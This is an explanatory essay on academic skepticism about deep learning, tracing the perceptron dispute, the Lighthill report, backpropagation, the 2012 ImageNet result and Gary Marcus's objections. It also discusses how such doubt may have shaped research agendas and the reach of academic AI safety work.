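# Academic skepticism about deep learning, research agendas and the impact of academic AI safety work

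## What academic skepticism means here, and how influence is measured

Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Engineers train a neural network, a program with many layers of connected nodes, by adjusting numerical weights until it makes fewer errors on data. University researchers have doubted neural networks since the 1950s. Some thought the networks could not learn certain things. Others expected them to stop improving well before they did what their builders hoped, or thought they received more money and attention than they deserved.

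In the 2010s some academics also began AI safety research, which is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect or limit serious harm from them. This raises two questions. If many academics thought powerful AI was remote or impossible, did that belief keep universities from studying the problems such AI would bring? And did the safety research that universities did anyway reach the people in governments and at frontier developers who could use it? Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

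### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in, standing for pixels or pieces of words, pass through the layers, and come out as a prediction. Each connection between nodes has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. The weights start out random and the predictions useless. During training the network predicts something about an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight $w$ the nudge is

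$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ a small number that sets the size of the step. Nobody writes the intermediate features by hand. In a network for images, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones combine them into faces or objects. The price of this is that researchers still understand poorly what goes on inside.

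A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, given the text so far. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. To write, the program picks a piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, a procedure called autoregressive decoding. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, but the predictor remains the core. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, described most other techniques of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from the predictor.

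Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the weights and similar numbers). In its simplest form, loss follows a power law in computing power $C$, $L = aC^{-b}$, so each doubling of $C$ cuts the loss by the same fraction. If $b$ were 0.05, a doubling would cut it by about 3.4 percent and a tenfold increase by 11 percent. The reduction per doubling is small, but there have been many doublings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, reports that computing power for the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

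The loss has not stopped falling either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. However, OpenAI measured this on its own computer code, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean a new ability. Sarma and colleagues call the relation between loss and general intelligence unclear, and much of the skeptics' case depends on that uncertainty.

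### Four skeptical claims

People called AI skeptics often disagree with one another. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley, a self-described skeptic, sorted them into eight groups and separately listed the psychologist Gary Marcus, who fit several. The groups ranged from cognitive scientists to critics of corporate power, and hardly any of their members thought AI was fake. Four distinct claims account for most of what skeptics say about deep learning.

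Some skeptics hold that deep learning cannot produce a particular ability, such as understanding language or reasoning about causes. The best-known phrase for this view is "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe systems that produce fluent text by matching patterns without comprehension. "Cannot" may mean that no such system ever could, which calls for something like a proof, or that present systems fail when tested. *Towards Formalizing Skepticism of Autoregressive Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), identifies a class of arguments between these two. They sound like remarks about current models but would, if correct, establish a fundamental limit that nobody has yet shown to exist.

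*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) replies directly to the in-principle version of skepticism. It argues that autoregressive decoding can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, even when the language model's weights are random. On this view, failures in experiments reflect prompts that do not draw out the right computation, rather than a built-in computational limit. The result removes one kind of skeptical argument, but because it covers untrained models, which are useless in practice, it does not show which abilities training will produce.

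Another form of skepticism holds that scaling will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do; some expert surveys use a stricter definition that requires machines to beat humans at every task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that LLMs lack world models, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan, and has proposed a different architecture that learns by observation. He still expects AGI to be reached, but by another route, and Riley found the same attitude among several cognitive scientists. The claim that scaling will fall short has also become harder to test, because it is no longer obvious what "scaling" covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to further training after the initial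 stage and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. A prediction that bigger models alone would disappoint could therefore prove correct even if AI keeps improving through these other methods.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing methods, turning them into products and adopting those products, and argue that large economic and social effects take decades. Their favourite precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and the benefits came some forty years later, after they had rearranged the whole factory. ChatGPT spread much faster, reaching 100 million users within two months, but signing up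 for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a firm around it. The argument is about how slowly society changes and doesn't depend on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it.

Finally, some critics charge that attention and money go to the wrong things or do harm, though their concerns differ. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that visions of salvation or extinction draw resources away from present problems and help a few companies consolidate control. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna stress harm to jobs, health, society and the environment. Other researchers complain only that their own field spends too much effort on making models larger. Critics can hold any of these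 views without believing that AI is weak. Riley observed that Gebru, Bender and their allies regard the power of these systems, and of the firms behind them, as significant and dangerous.

Narayanan's own position shows that someone can accept some of these claims without accepting them all. In his ICML keynote of July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he held firmly that AI will spread slowly, and that reorganising work around it will take decades and has not really started even in software engineering. Yet he told the audience "We're not AI skeptics", and accepted that in one sense AGI is already here, since today's models could transform the economy as people clear obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation or professional knowledge that nobody has written down. He was more doubtful about humanlike intelligence. He thought LLMs were nowhere close to the great leaps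 of scientific creativity, but he offered his reasons as hypotheses to test. (Four months later a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.) He also accepts a mild form of the misallocation charge, because he thinks his field pays too much attention to benchmarks.

The philosopher Dan Williams is a clearer case. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he is sympathetic to the arguments for gradual change, but he does not dismiss models as stochastic parrots or predict that deep learning will hit a wall. He wants the chance of imminent superintelligence to weigh heavily in collective decisions.

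None of the four claims settles whether AI is dangerous. In one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and an attacker could use such an agent whether or not it understands code. Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, its abilities could advance quickly inside a laboratory, and outsiders would then have little evidence of the progress. In autumn 2026 Narayanan wrote that he did not see an intelligence explosion as imminent, but that a closed loop in which AI improves AI could disrupt human control and was a good target for regulation. Conversely, a person may expect AGI very soon and expect it to be harmless. The number of skeptics is therefore a poor estimate of how many academics think safety research is pointless.

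### How a belief changes an agenda, and how research reaches its users

A belief about neural networks affects a field's research agenda, the set of problems people in the field pursue, only if it changes what somebody does. Most directly, it can change which problems a researcher chooses to work on. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) called views on controversies in the field "a major factor in deciding what work gets done".

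Other people's views also affect what gets researched. Peer reviewers decide which papers a conference accepts, and grant panels decide which proposals get money. A supervisor can make a thesis topic sound sensible or eccentric. Hiring committees decide who gets a permanent post, and so who supervises the next cohort. These effects happen at very different speeds. A reviewer can get a paper rejected in a month, while a department that hires nobody in a subfield for ten years ends up with no one to teach it.

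Mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think can have the same effect as colleagues' actual views. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may drop a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to look down on it. They therefore asked respondents to give their own opinion on each statement and to predict how many others would agree with it.

Some filters have little to do with belief. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring and comparing models, make papers easier to review because a paper that beats the previous best score is probably good. Narayanan argued in his keynote that this convenience has narrowed what the community looks for. A problem that yields no score may go unstudied even if nobody doubts its importance.

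Academic research can influence developers and governments in several ways. A developer may adopt a method, such as a training technique, or use a test and print the results in a system card, its published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. It may also hire the person who did the work. A government may follow advice that academics give in testimony or through a body like the one that produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included over 100 independent experts. Uptake means documented use of this kind. Citation is weaker evidence of influence, since a company's researchers can list a paper among related work without building on it. Hiring is the hardest to interpret, because the company may want the person's skill but have no interest in their research agenda, in which case the person moves from safety research to engineering.

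### What surveys, publication records and traced cases can show

Finding out what researchers believe requires asking them, because much skepticism never reaches a journal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications argue systematically against the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, so it takes its arguments from popular media. A search of the academic literature would miss most of that dispute.

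Surveys can misrepresent a field because of who responds. Michael and colleagues wanted authors with at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues. They counted 6,323 such people and heard from 327, about 5 percent. A random sample of that size would have a tolerable margin of error of about five percentage points, but this sample was geographically skewed. In the United States, the share was 58 percent of respondents, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's main association. In Asia and the Pacific, it was 8 percent of respondents, compared with 26 percent of members. Results also depend on wording. In the surveys of AI timelines that Sarma and colleagues reviewed, changing how a question was framed could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same. Stated beliefs also don't necessarily determine what researchers work on. For example,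 a respondent may call AGI an important concern and go back to work on machine translation.

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations, covers whole fields over decades. It can show when and at which institutions a topic grew, and which authors moved from a university to a company, but not researchers' motives. It also leaves out rejected papers, unfunded proposals, students who chose other topics, and whatever companies keep private.

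Case tracing follows a single result from a university to a product or a law. A convincing trace shows that the academic result came first, that the people who used it knew of it, and that they would not have arrived at the same thing without it. Documents can often establish the first two points. The third is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and frontier developers employ many people who might have had the idea themselves. Traced cases also favour successes, because few people write the history of an idea that nobody used.

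Secrecy, on the other hand, can make research look less influential than it is. Developers have commercial reasons to keep methods private, and Pachocki wrote that even releasing OpenAI's loss figures "took some consideration" because competitors would learn from them. Companies now publish more (twelve issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025), but if a company's publications show no trace of a piece of research, that is still only weak evidence that the company didn't use it.

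### Doubt and cost look alike

If a bibliometric study finds few university papers on how to train or control the most capable models, the publication count alone does not show whether academics doubted that such models mattered or wanted to work on them but lacked the means. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and university groups are short of computing power.

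The two explanations do make different predictions elsewhere. Doubt should keep people away from cheap problems as well as expensive ones, and some relevant work is cheap. At ICML, Narayanan described experiments that test whether AI agents can do machine learning research, with a budget of a few thousand dollars per agent. If academics neglect problems at that price, cost cannot be the whole explanation. A researcher who takes up safety work on large models as soon as she has the machines, after moving to industry, was probably short of machines before, although her new employer may also have changed her mind or assigned her the work. Skeptical arguments that researchers published before the costs rose cannot be a rationalisation of those costs.

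These comparisons can narrow down the explanation but not settle it, because skepticism and a lack of computing power can each cause the other. Researchers who cannot train large models have a motive to believe that large models are a dead end. A department that believed this in 2018 would have had little reason to apply for the computing power it lacked in 2023.

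## 1957 to 2011: How doubts about neural networks affected funding and publication

In 1957, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began developing the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images into categories. His Mark 1 had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid. Fixed connections linked the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which could receive signals from at most 40 sensors. Connections with adjustable weights linked the association units to eight output units. An output unit added up its weighted signals and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. After a mistake, the learning procedure shifted the weights towards the right answer. The perceptron convergence theorem showed that if some setting of the weights sorted all the examples correctly, this procedure would find one after finitely many corrections.

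The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for Rosenblatt's project and announced it to the press in 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A Tulsa newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". In his Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) used papers and interviews with people on both sides to reconstruct the quarrel that followed. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the grant at ONR, told Olazaran that a public agency has to publicise what it pays for. Rosenblatt's critics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought he wanted the attention. The most prominent critic was Marvin Minsky, who had gone to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx and argued with him at conferences for years.

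In 1963 the mathematician Seymour Papert joined Minsky at MIT, and the two set out to show what perceptrons could not do. Funding was part of their motive. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron groups were asking for bigger machines when the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and Papert later admitted that some hostility was behind the work. They published their book in 1969.

### A function that one threshold unit cannot compute

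The best-known limitation concerns a tiny function called exclusive-or, or XOR. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should give 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, gives 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0 \le \theta\\
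(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1 > \theta\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2 > \theta\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta \ge \theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

Adding a hidden unit $h$ between the inputs and the output solves this problem. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit fires when $x_1 + x_2 - 2h > 0.5$. For the input (1,1), the sum is 0, so the output unit stays off. The outputs for the other three cases are also correct.

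Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks long before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used XOR as its example and pointed out that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general rule for training the earlier layers. Rosenblatt's 1962 book included this problem in a list of fifteen open problems.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

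A perceptron can easily compute two-input XOR if it has an association unit connected to both inputs. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, therefore asked how many points each association unit must depend on as the retina, the grid of input points, grows. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points on which any one association unit depends. Some tasks need only a low order. Checking that a figure is convex, for example, only requires examining points three at a time. But to decide whether the number of black points is odd or even (parity), at least one unit must depend on the entire retina. The order needed to decide whether a figure is all in one piece also grows without limit, and on a 100 by 100 grid it is many hundreds of points. Perceptrons were attractive because they combined many small, local pieces of evidence, but these tasks require some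 units to depend on more and more points as the retina grows.

The proof that a perceptron cannot reliably detect connectedness when each of its units covers only a small patch of the image uses the same contradiction as the XOR proof. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing the left end in a certain way joins the pieces, and so does redrawing the right end, but redrawing both leaves the figure in two pieces. Let $S$ be the total evidence for "connected", minus the threshold, for the original figure. Redrawing the left end changes this total by $a$, and redrawing the right end changes it by $b$. If the perceptron classifies the original figure and both connected figures correctly, then $S \le 0$, $S + a > 0$ and $S + b > 0$, so $a$ and $b$ are both positive. No unit covers both ends, so redrawing both changes the total by $a + b$. The new total, $S + a + b$, is then also positive,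 so the perceptron classifies a disconnected figure as connected.

Minsky and Papert also had practical objections. For some patterns, the weights would have to vary so much in size that no simple analogue device could store them, and learning time could grow faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. In such cases the convergence theorem's guarantee was of little use, because trying every possible setting would also find the answer eventually.

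All of these results concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights, and Minsky and Papert proved nothing about machines with more. Near the end of the book, they wrote that they saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such machines, though they allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, called this judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was certainly a bad guess, but Minsky and Papert had presented it as one.

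Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He wrote that parity was a strange test for a model of human perception, because people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He also thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure, since perceptron researchers were mainly interested in networks with several layers and feedback. The reply was reasonable, but Block had no working method for training such networks.

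### Did the book end the funding?

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of online teaching notes, still teaches students that their book "nearly killed" neural network research. It says that the US defence research agency moved its money to symbolic AI (AI that manipulates explicit symbols and rules) and that departments stopped hiring, but adds that the downturn had several causes. Papert himself mocked the standard history as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site.

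Neural network research was already in decline before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had looked for a way to train networks with several layers but, in Widrow's words, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 it turned to adaptive filters, which were later used to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped at about the same time, as its money was running out, and hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on, but the Office of Naval Research (ONR) typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, and he never won the far larger grants available from the defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Marvin Denicoff, then at ONR, was certain that Rosenblatt's failure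 to win ARPA money came well before the book.

Skepticism could still have affected funding, because Minsky had been making his arguments in public since the late 1950s. Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute group, recalled needing up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund a robot project, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his background. This is fairly direct evidence that doubt influenced a funder, although Rosen was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier.

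Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the proofs of the single-layer perceptron's limits could be read as a reason either to give up on neural networks or to study deeper ones. In his view, the pessimistic reading became the official one because symbolic AI already had the laboratories, ARPA's support and access to digital computers. Rosenblatt's side had few comparable resources, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

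Olazaran's account explains well how a theorem about one kind of network came to discredit all of them, but it is less convincing about why people left the field. The school of sociology he followed in his thesis rules out technical superiority as a cause of how a controversy ends. Yet the people he interviewed kept returning to a technical failure. Rosen called training more than one layer the "most critical" problem and said everybody was aware of it. If Widrow had found a rule for training multiple layers in 1964, Minsky's arguments would probably have carried less weight.

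Hardware and budgets also mattered. Yovits doubted that a bigger grant would have helped Rosenblatt, because he thought a large machine built from the components of the time would have been pointless. American science budgets, which had soared after Sputnik, grew much more slowly from about 1965, and the Mansfield amendment to the defence budget for 1970 limited military research money to work with a direct military use. At a memorial in 1971, a Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for Rosenblatt's loss of funding, saying that hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". Those sums are hard to reconcile with Denicoff's, perhaps because Rosenblatt also had grants for other work, such as experiments on memory in rats.

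The book's own effect probably came later, on people who had not yet chosen a field. Minsky said in 1981 that it had been "too good" and had left nothing for students to do, and that as a result ten years passed without another significant paper on the subject. He was exaggerating, since Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan all worked on neural networks in the 1970s, mostly away from the main AI laboratories.

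### The Lighthill report hit symbolic AI harder

The British cuts of the 1970s had a different target from the criticism of perceptrons, although popular histories often treat the two as one episode. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He finished in 1972, and the council published his survey the next year with four commentaries as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots. He found respectable if disappointing progress in the first two, but work on the bridge had gone so badly that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field. He gave the general cause as the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search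 grows explosively as its stock of knowledge grows. Neural network models fell mostly under the nervous system heading, and he judged them fairly kindly if their builders had learned the biology.

Lighthill's independence was limited. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found archival evidence that the council had steered the report from an early stage. Agar also traced the report's criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill charged for 39 days' work. John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but cited no specific papers.

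Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly and that the next major British program did not come until the early 1980s. Such collapses also led many AI researchers to avoid speculating about where their field might lead. In the United States, by contrast, the main interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members when the report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No "First AI Winter"* in Communications of the ACM. Membership does not measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that depended on ARPA money may have suffered. But a general retreat from AI cannot explain why neural networks stayed marginal in a decade when the AI community nearly tripled.

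### Backpropagation and the argument from systematicity

The missing training rule arrived in public in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" in *Nature*. Rosenblatt's units jumped from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually changed nothing and gave no hint of which way to go. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly. Write $z_j$ for the total input to hidden unit $j$, $f$ for the smooth function that turns it into an output, and $w_{jk}$ for the weight from $j$ to unit $k$ in the next layer. The share of the error due to unit $j$ is then

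$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

so the program works out the $\delta$ values at the output first and passes them back one layer at a time. Each weight then moves against its own contribution to the error, as in the training of today's models.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained such networks on XOR and parity, and wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. They had no convergence theorem, because the procedure can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert replied that little of significance had changed, because success on small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones. Paul Werbos had described essentially the same method in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but few people noticed. A more active field might have picked it up sooner. This possible delay is the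 best candidate for real harm from the earlier pessimism, though nobody can say how many years were lost.

The next major objection came from cognitive science. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in "Connectionism and cognitive architecture" that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They said a symbolic system explains this because both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement and the same rules apply to both. A neural network may happen to represent both thoughts, but an engineer could just as easily build one that represents only the first, so in their view a neural network theory of the mind leaves systematicity as an accident. They added that a network that does contain such parts and rules merely implements a symbolic system, so the symbolic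 theory still provides the explanation.

Paul Smolensky answered with the tensor product. This method assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each word and to each role, such as lover or beloved, then multiplies each word's vector by its role's vector and adds the results. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then become different patterns over the same units, and a further multiplication recovers who loves whom. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John and Mary are not present in the sum as separate parts that could cause anything, and that networks need not use such a code. Also in 1990, David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by operating on compressed codes without unpacking them into words, and it succeeded on sentences outside its training set. He added that the original argument would also count against the brain, which is itself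 a network of neurons.

Smolensky and Chalmers showed that networks can have structured representations, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why ordinary training should produce them remained open. That question is as much empirical as philosophical. It also had little bearing on engineering, because a program can read a cheque without being able to think that John loves Mary.

### Rejected papers and a small Canadian program

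Banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but there was too little digital data to train them for most other uses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a two-decade slump in AI as a whole after the collapse of the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Machine learning researchers moved to support vector machines, whose training always finds the best solution to a well-defined mathematical problem. On the small datasets of the time, these often matched or beat neural networks.

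Researchers active around 2000 remember that neural network papers could not get published. The best written evidence comes from 2003, before neural networks returned to favour. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft Research reported that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out in 2000 that acceptance was negatively correlated with the words "neural networks" in a title and positively correlated with "support vector machines". Authors therefore had reason to avoid the phrase "neural networks", though the correlation doesn't prove prejudice, since the better researchers may already have switched methods. In a 2012 letter, Yann LeCun, then at New York University, withdrew a paper from a computer vision conference after reviewers had given it very low scores but before the conference had made a decision. He told the organisers that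 reviewers there were too often clueless about his methods or hostile to them. Another leading conference published the paper that year.

The evidence for other well-known cases comes partly from participants' memories. Hinton has said that a conference rejected a paper on deep learning because it had already accepted one. Researchers held a deep learning meeting alongside NIPS in December 2007, and its programme survives. According to the organisers, they held it unofficially because NIPS had refused their proposal. Conferences kept their reviews confidential, so nobody can check whether they treated neural network papers differently from others of similar quality.

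The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-running groups of researchers from different universities, helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception under his direction, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal among the members. CIFAR paid mainly for meetings and researchers' time, and their laboratories depended on other grants. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time, and reached an error rate of 1.25 percent on a standard test of handwritten digits, against 1.4 percent for a support vector machine. In their acknowledgements they credit Canada's science research council and the British Gatsby Charitable Foundation, among others, and list Hinton as a CIFAR fellow. The acknowledgements suggest that CIFAR kept a scattered group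 in touch while several patient funders paid for the research, a more modest role than members later gave it when they said it had saved the field.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

The ImageNet competition gave researchers 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses for each new photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right. The best entries had error rates of 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network system and got 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which used older methods, got 26.2 percent. The winning system averaged several networks, some trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but even without those pictures the error rate was 16.4 percent.

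Each network had 60 million parameters and learned by backpropagation, which was then 26 years old. Training one took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Nobody could have done this in 1969 or in 1990, so the people who left the field in between had not simply misjudged the evidence. But someone had to stay in the field to use the photographs and graphics cards when they became available, and those who did had relied on small grants from funders who didn't insist on quick results. Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems are still correct, but they apply to a single layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed units that each take input from part of the picture, whereas Krizhevsky's network had eight layers, all adjustable.

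## 2012 to 2022: Critics ask what deep learning has learned

After the ImageNet result of 2012, it was hard to deny that neural networks worked. Within five years they also led in speech recognition and machine translation. Critics accepted the scores but asked what the networks had learned to get them. Most of these critics were cognitive scientists and linguists at universities, and few wanted deep learning research to stop. Many of their arguments went back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's in 1988, but the critics could now test those arguments on systems that people used.

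### People learn a video game faster

DeepMind had built a program, the deep Q-network (DQN), that learned Atari video games from the pixels and the score alone. It matched or beat a professional games player on 29 of 49 games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) examined Frostbite, a game the DQN played badly, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of practice, the DQN got less than 10 percent of the score of the professional, who had practised for about two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83 percent, but after two hours of practice it still played almost at random. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

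Someone who has learned Frostbite can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every floe exactly once, with little or no further practice, but the DQN would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues thought people manage this because they build models of how the world works, whereas the DQN matched patterns on the screen to moves of the joystick. They thought such models require an infant's grasp of physical objects and other people's goals, a notion of cause, the ability to build new ideas from old parts, and experience in learning how to learn. They allowed that a network might learn these things without engineers writing them in by hand.

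A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since the human player brings years of experience to the game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. They were right that the network lacked prior knowledge, but developers later supplied it by pretraining networks on enormous amounts of text and then adapting them to particular tasks, a method that owed little to cognitive science. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The complaint about efficiency still stands, because such a model is trained on far more text than any person could read.

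### Gary Marcus's ten objections

In 1997 the psychologist Gary Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied those and some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number, for example outputting 14 when given 15.

This happened because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to $\delta x$, the receiving unit's share of the error times the incoming signal. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always $x = 0$ during training, and the weights leading out of it never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to stay off, so 15, which is 1111 in binary, became 1110, or 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

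The training examples fit "copy the number" and "copy everything but the last digit, then write 0" equally well. People pick the first rule because they already have the idea of copying and can apply it to anything. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate among their training examples and cannot go beyond them. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) returned to this experiment as the main reason to look for other methods, and set out ten objections to deep learning.

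The objections about learning are that deep learning needs too much data, transfers badly to slightly different situations, and assumes a world that stays the same. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, listeners know at once whether they have any, while a network of 2018 would have needed many labelled examples. Researchers at the company Vicarious had found that a successor to the DQN, trained on Breakout, failed when they changed the height of the paddle.

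Another group of criticisms concerns knowledge and reasoning. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no natural way to represent clauses inside clauses, struggled with inferences that a text leaves unstated, ignored what people already know about a subject, and could not inherently tell causes from correlations. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer everyday questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

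The remaining objections were about trust. Nobody could see why a network gave its answer, small changes to its input could fool it (one network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle), and engineers could not guarantee that a system that worked in one setting would work in another.

Marcus qualified most of these with the words "thus far" and wrote that researchers should keep deep learning as one tool among many. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, lists his proposals: learning without labels, hybrids with symbol manipulation (now usually called neurosymbolic AI), ideas from psychology, and harder challenges. Marcus most feared that the field would get stuck on a class of models that gave easy successes and neglect riskier ideas. Tsimenidis (2020) repeated the worry in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, suggesting that scientists found new applications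 more attractive than work on the method's weaknesses. Neither Marcus nor Tsimenidis supplied data on what researchers chose to work on.

The objections about knowledge and reasoning became outdated fastest. Within about a year, researchers could recover something close to a sentence's grammatical tree from the internal activity of a network that nobody had taught grammar. Chatbots now answer the polyester question and can advise a cyclist with a rope caught in the spokes, a problem for which Marcus said there was no training set. The objections about trust have held up much better. They also overlap heavily with the topics of AI safety research, although Marcus did not present them that way and wrote that apocalyptic fears still seemed "stuff of science fiction".

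### SCAN: a new verb defeats a translator

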